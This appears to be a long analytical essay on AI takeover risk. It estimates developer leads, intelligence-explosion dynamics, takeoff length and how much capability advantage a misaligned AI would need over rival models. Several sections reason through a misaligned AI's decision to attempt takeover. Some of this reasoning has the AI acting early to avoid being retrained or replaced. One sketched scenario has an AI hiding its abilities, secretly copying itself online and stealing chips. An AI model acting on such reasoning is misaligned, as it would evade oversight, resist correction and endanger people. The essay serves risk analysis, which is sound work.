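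In their simplest illustration, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take three papers and then 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite in the model after eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it needs more.

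Eth and Davidson capture this with a number r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If quality is proportional to total research raised to the power r, and AIs add to that total at a rate proportional to their quality, then

k = 1 − 1 ÷ r

Progress accelerates if r is above one. An r of 2 gives k = 0.5, so the k = 0.5 rows in the table above represent fairly strong returns. The k = 1 rows are a limiting case in which every software doubling takes the same amount of research.

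Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI's analyses of separate fields.

| Field | r | k |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | 0.38 |
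| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.75 |

They consider image recognition more relevant to frontier AI than the other fields Epoch studied, but the estimate for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with progress either accelerating explosively or fizzling out. Epoch measured the number of researchers by counting people who published papers, so a change in the average researcher's ability would distort the result. The estimate for algorithms in general depends on even rougher measures, such as the number of computer science degrees.

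The estimates leave out some sources of progress. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and instructions, multiply the gains from better training methods. Eth and Davidson think counting these improvements could double r, and counting gains in what AIs can do, as well as in how efficiently they run, could double it again. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because developers made the historical gains while their supply of chips was growing. On that basis they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming a fixed supply of chips and no deliberate slowdown.

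The lower range gives k between −1 and 0.5, so progress might not accelerate at all. A time lead could become a large capability lead either way. As an illustration, Eth and Davidson suppose that software quality first doubles in a month. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last, and software quality in the formula becomes infinite after about 3.4 months. A follower four months behind would not have automated its research by then. A follower one month behind would have software about 12 times worse than the leader's at the end of the third month.

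If r is 0.7, progress slows, and successive doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After four months, when a follower four months behind had just automated its own research, the leader's software would still be about eight times as good as the follower's. By the end of the first year, it would be only about twice as good. In a fizzle, then, the danger of a much stronger leader is greatest early on, before followers have automated their research.

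Eth and Davidson's calculations don't account for the inefficiency of parallel work. A hundred AI researchers working for one month may achieve less than one working for a hundred months, because they repeat each other's experiments or have to wait for each other's results. Including this effect would bring growth closer to exponential for both high and low values of r.

People could also deliberately keep growth close to exponential. Eth and Davidson compare this to the COVID pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell. They suggest that developers could agree not to let AI speed up software progress beyond, for example, five times its recent pace without extra safeguards. If software had been improving threefold a year, five times that pace would be 243-fold a year, and a developer with a four-month lead would have software about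 six times better. Such a limit would slow the leader but still leave it ahead of the rest of the field.

### Whether chips or training time would stop it

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if thought and experiments are complementary, meaning that more of one is little use without more of the other, software progress could accelerate only until computing power ran short. Epoch AI adds that it knows of no good estimate of how complementary they are.

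Economists often model this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that one parameter, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace the other:

research rate = [½ × thought^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is below zero and experiments stay fixed, even unlimited thought can raise the research rate only to a ceiling. With equal weights of one half, chosen for illustration, that ceiling is twice the starting rate if ρ is −1, four times if it is −0.5 and 32 times if it is −0.2. A leader would gain little from automating research first if the ceiling were twice the starting rate, but if it were 32 times, a lead of a few months could be decisive.

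Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thought can replace experiments. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 2014 to 2024, and fitted two versions of the formula to it. The two versions gave conflicting results, so the data don't settle the question.

The formula may be wrong. It treats the two inputs alike, so it also implies that unlimited chips could speed up a fixed number of human researchers only up to a limit. Someone using it in 2012, when researchers had far fewer chips, could have concluded that more chips would soon stop helping. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* compares the formula with a model based on the work of the economist Charles Jones, in which research gets harder as knowledge accumulates. No one can yet measure how research would progress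 with automated researchers and a fixed number of chips, and there is no historical precedent, so both researchers who expect a fast takeoff and those who expect a slow one have to rely largely on intuition.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why AI researchers might need fewer chips than the objection assumes. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Developers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could check experiments for mistakes before running them, choose the most informative ones and stop them once the result was clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as building better tools around an existing model.

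Reducing the computing that experiments need helps less if the experiments have to grow along with the models. Eth and Davidson concede that once the best model is very large, an experiment on a GPT-3-sized one may reveal little about it. Some methods also work well only in large models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that better methods reduced the computing needed for a given result by 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If new methods help mostly in ever-larger models, software progress would slow once the supply of chips stopped growing.

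How much chips limit research also affects which followers could stay close. If experiments are the bottleneck, a follower with more chips could overtake a leader with better AIs. If thought can largely replace experiments, the first developer to automate its research could pull away even from rivals with more chips. The two estimates from Whitfill and Wu are consistent with either case.

Training time is a separate limit. The largest training runs take months, and an AI that designs a better successor still has to wait for it to be trained. Efficiency gains could shorten each run, but a developer can't use the same gains to train a larger model.

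Eth and Davidson calculate how long a series of successively shorter training runs would last. If the first takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, even an endless series would finish within 20 months. If each takes 75 per cent as long, the series would finish within eight months. Davidson estimated that the need for training would make the step from the first automated researchers to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

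A developer four months behind the leader could automate its own research halfway through an intelligence explosion that took eight months, or a fifth of the way through one that took 20 months. If developers found ways to improve their AIs without long training runs, the explosion might be over before the follower automated its research.

### How long takeoff might last

In 2023 Tom Davidson published one of the first formal models of takeoff. He included growth in spending on chips and progress in chip design as well as software. He measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to the point when it could do all of them. His estimates, conditional on AI of that kind arriving by 2100, were:

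| Length of takeoff | Whole economy | AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Davidson expected AI to automate parts of AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so takeoff is slower when measured by AI research alone. By the time AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research. He thought going from AI that matched human professionals to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

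A four-month lead is a ninth of a three-year takeoff but longer than an entire three-month one. Under Davidson's estimates, a follower four months behind would probably get well into takeoff before the leader finished. But he also gave about a one-in-ten chance of a takeoff so short that the leader would finish before the follower started.

Some of his assumptions now look cautious. His median estimate was that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ calculations using 2020 methods. He said that if it took about 10³¹, the chance of an economy-wide takeoff in under a year would rise from 25 to 40 per cent. Much of the speed in that model came from a rapid increase in spending on chips, but in 2025 he and Eth argued that software progress alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion.

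The order of events has been closer to what he expected. He had guessed that AI would speed up AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times by the time it could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed in 2026 estimated their own gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. In another survey, of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Self-reported gains are unreliable, and a worker who writes code faster doesn't necessarily speed up research by as much. But both surveys fit the view that AI is changing research well before it changes the wider economy.

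### The feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could now speed up without any growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than one:

1. The return to research, which is how much the efficiency of AI methods improves when research effort grows.

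2. The response of research effort to better AI.

3. The response of AI's abilities to more efficient methods.

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency, research staff and computing for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. This is Eth and Davidson's r, and 1 is the threshold between explosion and fizzle for fully automated research. They estimate the response of AI's abilities by comparing ECI scores with the computing used in training, and find that a model gains about 6.5 points when effective computing rises 2.7-fold. The response of research effort then has to exceed 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

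Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive. Nobody has measured that directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the gain per point may be even lower. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough.

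The result depends heavily on how fast methods are improving. Besides the threefold yearly gain they use, Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of tenfold for all the software that goes into a model. With research effort still tripling each year, this would raise the return to research to about 2.1. Here is the product of the three numbers under both estimates:

| Total gain in productivity over 16 ECI points | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 10-fold a year |
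|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The product exceeds one only when the calculation uses both the faster estimate of progress and Anthropic's fourfold gain. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding AIs grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. If effort is growing faster, each unit of it is producing less, and the product is smaller. So the feedback is more likely than not still too weak, but the margin is small enough that better data could overturn that conclusion.

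Public models don't show acceleration either. The highest ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, a four-month lead at that pace is equivalent to about twice the effective compute. But a developer that had recently accelerated might not have released the models that would show it. The steady pace has also depended on rapidly growing inputs. Staff at frontier developers has grown two- to threefold a year, and the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold.

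The feedback is probably getting stronger. In a comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview's decisions about AI research beat those of human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures how much faster research went, because writing code is only one part of research and humans still chose the questions. But they are evidence that an average over the past 16 points will understate the effect of the next few.

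Forecasters disagreed about how soon this might lead to much faster progress. In a 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective computing would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, since an AI could build its successor without progress becoming three times as fast.

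Money could strengthen a leader's feedback loop. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly happening at individual companies, although investors still finance much of the spending. If the leader attracted most of the new money, its share of chips would grow during takeoff, and followers could fall further behind even if they learned all of its methods. A leader that kept its best AI private would give up some of this revenue. Kokotajlo listed that loss among the factors that might shorten a lead, because rivals that sold their discoveries could outcompete a project that hoarded its own.

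Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill between developers could become large gaps in effective capability and power. They also describe two ways acceleration might produce a smaller or narrower gap than the formulas imply.

One possibility is a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each use half the computing, and AIs can improve only one of them. Even if the AIs cut that process's computing to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then stall until someone improved the other process. During the stall, followers could make the same gains and return to their earlier distance behind the leader. A leader would therefore need to attempt a takeover during the spurt to take advantage of its larger lead.

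The other is an acceleration that covers only some abilities. AI can improve most quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as software, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. The feedback loop requires AIs to be good at improving AI, but not at running factories or negotiating. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities, though they say it could lead to broader discoveries, such as AIs that learn efficiently while in use. A leader might then be many times better than its nearest rival at AI research, and perhaps at cyber operations, but only its usual few months ahead in logistics or politics. It would have no close rivals in some of the fields it needed for a takeover, but several in others.

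## How large a lead a takeover would need

A rival model four months behind would be close enough to matter if a takeover needed a two-year lead, but not if it needed only two weeks. No AI has taken over, so estimates of the necessary lead come from history and from simple models of conflict.

### Thirty years at a faster pace

Kokotajlo based his 2019 estimate on Paul Christiano's view that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He asked how large a lead over everyone else a country would have needed to conquer the world at any time in the past 300 years.

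To compare countries from different periods, he borrowed Elo ratings from chess, which turn the difference between two players' scores into a chance of winning. A player rated d points above an opponent should win with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points gives about a 90 per cent chance. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and also about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them roughly a 15 per cent chance.

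He claimed that on several occasions the strongest country was at least 400 rating points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. Most of his evidence is military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. In a battle between aircraft built 30 years apart, he thought, only ammunition would limit the newer side. He is not a historian and the ratings are guesses, but he was fairly confident of the claim.

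If 30 years was enough then, three years should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and just under four months when it is 100 times faster. Dividing 30 years by a particular lead gives the speed-up at which that lead would be worth 30 years. The leads in this table come from the earlier estimates for today's developers.

| Time lead | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
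| 1.5 months | Leading developers, low estimate | 240 times |
| 4 months | Leading developers, by release date | 90 times |
| 6.5 months | Leading developers, high estimate | 55 times |
| 10.5 months | Closed over open-weight developers, high estimate | 34 times |

By this standard, a typical lead over another top developer would be enough only near the upper end of Christiano's range.

Kokotajlo was more optimistic about a leader's chances. He described a project whose lead shrinks from a year to six months, and equated those six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That requires progress to be 30 to 300 times faster, but he started from a range of 10 to 100 times, which makes six months worth only 5 to 50 years. He put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more. He later found a mistake in his reasoning about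 time leads, but it affects how a leader would get so far ahead, not how far ahead it would need to be.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a similar range in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He suggests that a lead of one to three years in the race to superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War.

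### Supply chains and control

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that Germany's army of 1939 would have failed in 1910. It had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve and relied on trade with the Soviet Union and others. The factories of 1910 couldn't have replaced those imports with enough fuel and steel of good enough quality. The commenter thought Europe would have fallen as fast as the tanks arrived, but the tanks would then have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have captured western Europe's industry first, or rebuilt its own economy within a year or two. After further argument, he acknowledged that the commenter might be right.

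An AI would have a similar problem, because it would depend on people to make its chips and run its power stations. Christiano's comparison was with the Industrial Revolution, which changed the whole economy. If only AI research became 100 times faster, a four-month lead would be worth 30 years of software progress but only four months of progress in factories, ships and weapons. In that case, the comparison works only if better software quickly gives the leader better machines or control of other people's machines.

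The same commenter pointed to the American invasion of Afghanistan. Most of the serious weapons there dated from the Soviet-Afghan War, which ended in 1989, yet the invasion was a political defeat for the United States. Kokotajlo agreed about the case but wasn't sure what it implied for AI. One possible lesson is that defeating an army takes a smaller advantage than controlling a country. A takeover requires control, but a misaligned AI might need the population's cooperation less than an occupying army does, so the Afghan case probably overstates the difficulty.

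### Countries and companies

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He didn't think a company could do the same, because a project would need to account for a large share of the world's spending before it could have more computing power than everyone else combined. At that scale, he wrote, the project would be a "coalition of states".

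Five years earlier, in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group, Christiano had estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He added that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. A reader objected that a project might only need to overcome the world's armed forces, not outproduce its whole economy. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to producing things than to war, so governments were more likely to seize a very productive firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs.

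The required gain falls as the project's budget grows. A developer spending $100 billion a year would need to become 100 times more productive to match the same target, compared with 10,000 times for one spending $1 billion. Christiano's objection is therefore weaker for today's leading developers, which spend far more than a billion dollars, than it was for the projects of 2014.

Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that the historical cases involve countries that were already a sizeable fraction of the world. A project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources would have to double about 17 times to match the world, and a 30-year lead does little to explain how it would do that.

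Kokotajlo replied that a small group can take over a large one. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico he had, by Kokotajlo's rough guess, less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population, yet he ruled it three years later. Francisco Pizarro then did much the same in Peru. Grace's group had debated these conquests earlier, and some readers objected that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, carried diseases the local people had no immunity to, and gained many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find human allies, and might work behind the scenes for one human faction against another.

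The conquests show that a small group can defeat a much larger one, but the Aztecs and Incas had no ally as advanced as Spain. Kokotajlo himself wrote in his post that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't resisted. No country got 30 years ahead of every rival during the Industrial Revolution, and the few leading countries kept one another in check. A lead over the average opponent is therefore not enough if the closest rival in capability can intervene.

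### Past technology races and their lags

If leaks and spying speed up less than research does, a leader might keep its discoveries secret for longer, relative to the pace of progress, than those countries did. England tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country and failed, but Kokotajlo thought an AI project would be much easier to seal than a whole economy. He was unsure how much leaks would increase, since new AI tools might help spies as well as the people trying to stop them.

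Readers disagreed about what happens after a leak. One thought 0.3 years, or even three, might be too short for a follower to learn to use stolen code as skilfully as the leader. Another expected this learning to speed up along with everything else, because AI could automate much of the testing and adjustment. A third doubted that designs matter so much, because each time a new kind of battleship appeared, every country with enough shipyards switched to it and the race started again.

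Bostrom's book gives some idea of how long followers have taken to catch up in the past, using six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important for military or symbolic reasons. The follower was about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months behind. Grace summarises Bostrom's finding as gaps of a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

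Three of these six lags are four months or less. The other three are at least three years, the lead Kokotajlo required at the slowest pace. Five of the six are longer than 0.3 years, the lead he thought might be enough at the fastest pace. On that comparison, leads large enough for a takeover look quite common.

But these lags date from a time when technology advanced at its ordinary pace. If copying speeds up as much as invention does, a four-year lag becomes about five months when progress is ten times faster and about two weeks when it is 100 times faster. The leader's technological lead would then be no larger than that of the United States in 1949. The argument for 0.3 to 3 years works only if invention speeds up much more than copying. Bostrom notes that lags have narrowed over the long run. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, far longer than any modern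 technology has stayed exclusive. He adds that lags might widen again, because a follower too far behind may not understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them.

Even the long lags did not lead to world domination. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and readers in Grace's group disagreed about whether it could have used them to dominate the world. One thought it could have, by attacking while it was building up its stockpile. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it. The United States never tried, so the historical record doesn't show who was right. A third reader thought a human government would reject a plan that was equally likely to end in global control or destruction, while an AI with less fear of losing might accept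 it.

Bostrom compared the lags with the length of takeoff. They are much longer than a takeoff of days and much shorter than one of decades. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives his definition of a moderate takeoff as one that lasts months or years. In that case, the leader might finish its takeoff alone or alongside other projects.

### Whether a smaller advantage is enough

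Bostrom asks whether one project would get far enough ahead to dominate everyone. Sotala (2018) suggests that the first dangerous AI may need a smaller lead. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough superiority, in technology and other respects, to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. An AI could have this kind of advantage without being able to take over the world.

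How capable an AI must be to take over depends on the world's defences. Sotala notes that the same offensive ability could be a major danger in a poorly defended world but a minor one in a well-defended world. A major strategic advantage is therefore a lead over the defences, and an AI could have one without being ahead of any other AI. Several developers' AIs could gain such an advantage in the same month. A rival AI of similar ability would protect people only if someone were already using it for defence.

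The lead an AI needs also depends on its goals. Sotala points out that an AI that cares about people alive today would have to take over less destructively than an indifferent one, and that this could require greater ability. But even an indifferent AI may depend on the human economy, so it runs less risk the more precisely it can target its opponents' resources and spare its own. This is harder against a capable rival, which might be using the same data centres and power grid.

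An AI with less than a decisive advantage could still lead to a worse outcome later. Sotala expects a catastrophe to weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, which could make the next out-of-control AI more damaging. The first serious takeover attempt may therefore come from an AI well short of a decisive advantage, and if that attempt fails, a near-peer could face a much weaker world.

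### How long a takeover would take

The longer a takeover lasts, the stronger the follower becomes by the end. Suppose the takeover lasts D months, the follower is L months behind, and both keep improving at the same speed. The follower begins with the ability the leader had L months earlier and ends with the ability the leader had D − L months into the takeover.

If the takeover lasts six months and the follower is four months behind, the follower reaches the leader's starting level after four months. By the end, it is where the leader was two months into the takeover. The table gives the results for other lengths and leads. Positive numbers are how many months past the leader's starting level the follower gets, and negative numbers are how many months short it falls.

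| Length of takeover | Follower 1.5 months behind | 4 months behind | 6.5 months behind | 10.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.5 | −3 | −5.5 | −9.5 |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| 12 months | 10.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 24 months | 22.5 | 20 | 17.5 | 13.5 |

None of these followers would overtake most leaders of its day within a month. In a takeover lasting a year, all of them would pass the leader's starting level. The leader would have kept improving and would still be L months ahead, but each follower would now have an AI strong enough to have started the takeover itself. The leader would therefore need a plan that works against a much stronger opponent than the one it faced on the first day.

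The two sides might not improve at the same speed. If the takeover halved the pace of the follower's research, the follower in the six-month example would end one month short of the leader's starting level instead of two months past it. The leader could also slow down, because chips it uses for the takeover can't run experiments. If people noticed the attempt, they might give the follower more chips, or they might shut down every advanced AI, including the one best able to help them.

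Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add the time needed to prepare a defence. In the simplest version of their model, the leader starts preparing an attack as soon as it is able to, and the follower starts preparing a defence when it reaches the same stage. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

The length of takeoff drops out of the formula because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. Rearranging gives the lead a takeover needs:

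lag > attack time − defence time

If an attack takes six months to prepare and a defence takes two, the leader needs a lead of more than four months. If the defence takes longer than the attack, any lead is enough.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also allow for uncertainty by giving each time a range. If the lag is about 60 days, the attack takes about six days to prepare and the defence takes about three, the leader is almost certain to win. If the lag is 15 days, the attack takes 30 and the defence takes three, its chance is about 0.3 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and the second case combines a shorter lag with an attack that takes five times as long to prepare. A lag of 15 days would still be ample for a six-day attack, but a 30-day attack would need a lag of more than 27 days. Even the low estimate for today's leading developers, 1.5 months, is longer than that.

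Which side takes longer to prepare may depend on how much each invests. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that a cyberattack succeeds if it finds a flaw the defender has missed. If each side looks just hard enough to find one flaw, they will probably find different ones and the attack will succeed, but it will fail if the defender can find and fix nearly all of them. A near-peer model that started working on defence long before an attack would therefore be much more useful than one enlisted after the attack began.

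If attacking first is enough to win, two AIs could each have a decisive strategic advantage at the same time. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union, which each had an arsenal large enough to destroy the other. He expected several AIs to have such an opportunity at different times and not use it, because they were uncertain. Kokotajlo liked the point. If it is right, the size of an AI's lead matters less than whether the AI knows it has one.

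### Acting early or waiting

A misaligned AI that isn't yet strong enough to be confident of success could attempt a takeover anyway or wait. Waiting lets it become stronger, but its rivals become stronger too, and its developer may replace it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the decision as a gamble. Let V be the value the AI places on winning, F the value of trying and failing, and N the value of not trying. An AI that maximises expected value attacks when its chance of success is greater than

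(N − F) ÷ (V − F)

If an AI values winning at 1, failing at 0 and not trying at 0.3, it attacks when it thinks its chance of winning is above 30 per cent. If it values not trying no more than failing, it attacks when it thinks it has any chance of winning.

An AI that expects its developer to change or retire it could be close to that last case. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a forum post, notes that developers might alter the AI's goals during training, or abandon the model for a better one. Either would be a disaster for the AI, so it might attempt a takeover before it had enough resources. The LessWrong question *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning* suggests that an AI of roughly human ability might act despite poor odds for a similar reason, because it would know that developers were building more capable AIs that were unlikely to share its goals.

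As an illustration, suppose an AI's takeover attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success now and would have a 60 per cent chance in six months. Each month it waits, there is some risk that a rival acts first or its developer replaces it. If that risk is 10 per cent a month, the AI has a 53 per cent chance of avoiding both for six months, so waiting gives it about a 32 per cent chance of success overall. If the risk is 20 per cent a month, waiting gives it only a 16 per cent chance, which is worse than acting now. Acting and waiting are equally good at a risk of about 17 per cent a month. A close rival could therefore make an AI act while it is still likely to fail.

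Sotala reaches the same conclusion without numbers. Two AIs that could each gain a decisive advantage with enough preparation would each have a reason to act before the other, even with a slim chance of success, if they thought waiting would lower that chance. In one of his scenarios, many weak, misaligned AIs each try to break away because another might be stronger. He adds that an AI might want only enough independence to defend itself against other AIs' takeover attempts, rather than to take over itself.

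The same logic applies to countries. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a country that has nuclear weapons, knows its rival will have them next year, and must use its advantage now or lose it. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s for this reason. The United States didn't, which shows that knowing an advantage will disappear doesn't always persuade its holder to act.

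Uncertainty about rivals could also restrain an AI. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less likely to attack and more likely to prepare a defence, because its attack is less likely to work and others are more likely to attack it. Each additional rival makes attacking less attractive, since the AI has to divide its resources and defeat all of them. Because developers keep some models secret, an AI could easily be unsure whether it leads.

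Mistakes could instead make an AI act too soon. Bayesian Investor's *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023) predicts that an AI that wrongly believes it can take over will come before one that really can. The first such AIs would be very good at tasks with quick feedback, such as influencing public opinion, but weaker at fighting wars, where they couldn't test their understanding of cause and effect in advance. An AI that judged its chances in war by its success elsewhere could badly overestimate them. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* also considers an AI that has goals and understands its situation before it can win quickly and reliably, but describes this as not very likely.

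A leader whose research is accelerating could gain a lot by waiting, because the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in capability. If it could count on keeping its time lead, it would do best to wait until the capability gap was near its largest. A leader with a rival close behind, or with a successor already in training, has less reason to expect to stay ahead. An AI is therefore most likely to attempt a takeover early, when its advantage over everyone is small, in the same cases where it is most likely to face near-peers.

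## Rivals in the main takeover scenarios

The best-known accounts of AI takeover disagree about how close rival AIs would be to the leading one. This is partly a disagreement about how quickly developers copy one another, which can be measured. The accounts also disagree about whether an AI slightly weaker than the leader would be any use against it, and studying today's models can't settle that.

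### One system past a threshold

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's account, one AI becomes good enough at improving itself that it gets far ahead before any other AI can matter. It doesn't need a long head start. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky gave the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which had been close to doing so an hour earlier.

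He applies the same idea to deception. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators does nothing, because it expects to be caught, but one that can hide everything attempts a takeover. The second might exist only two hours after the first, and the two would score almost the same on any measure of ability.

Yudkowsky also sketches how an AI might improve itself, and stresses that this is one route among many. A developer has an AI that helps build smaller AIs, and has the next version work on its own design. The result is much better at AI research, so the developer gives it ten times as much computing power. It becomes general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities, and secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. The copy steals chips and runs experiments until it is superintelligent.

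This account assumes that a small improvement in AI technology can cause a huge jump in capability. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "tech" but less than a tenth of humanity's impact on the environment. If AI has a similar threshold, the gaps between models below it are a poor guide to how far ahead a model would be after crossing it.

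Crossing a threshold first leaves the leader without rivals only if the leader then uses its new abilities to take control of the world before the next developer crosses it. A lead of a few months would be enough only if the takeover were quick.

By 2025 Yudkowsky left open whether a single AI would win. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of his book with Nate Soares, says it is unclear whether several smarter-than-human AIs of similar ability will exist. One AI might make a breakthrough and dominate the rest. Several might instead build a joint successor that represents their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. Humans lose control in all of these cases, so the book's pessimistic conclusion doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is.

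### Progress spread over many developers

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson said he expected AI to improve through many modest advances by many organisations, which would trade with and copy one another. He thought this would keep any project from getting far ahead using only its own discoveries. He compared Yudkowsky's scenario to a start-up that secretly builds tools for making better tools until it can outcompete the whole economy. The closest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to speed up its own work. The team invented the mouse but never got far ahead of the rest of the industry.

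Hanson's argument depends on how much of the leader's technology is its own. Suppose ten developers each make 100 equally valuable discoveries. If one hoards its discoveries while the others share theirs openly, it has 1,000 and the others each have 900, a lead of 11 per cent. If the others stop sharing with it, it has only 100. If one developer instead makes 700 of the 1,000 discoveries and hoards them, it has 1,000 and the others have 300.

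Developers have copied one another since then much as Hanson expected. But few of them can afford to build frontier models, which means that far fewer organisations contribute to frontier progress than his account implies. His premise would hold even less well during takeoff if the leader's own AIs did most of its research.

### Whether a slightly weaker AI is useful

Paul Christiano, who argues that rivals would be close, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 per cent a year, so in a slow takeoff the world would be changing very quickly before the most powerful AI arrived.

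He argues that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly worse one, and that this earlier AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The first superintelligence would therefore appear in a world that already had AIs nearly as strong.

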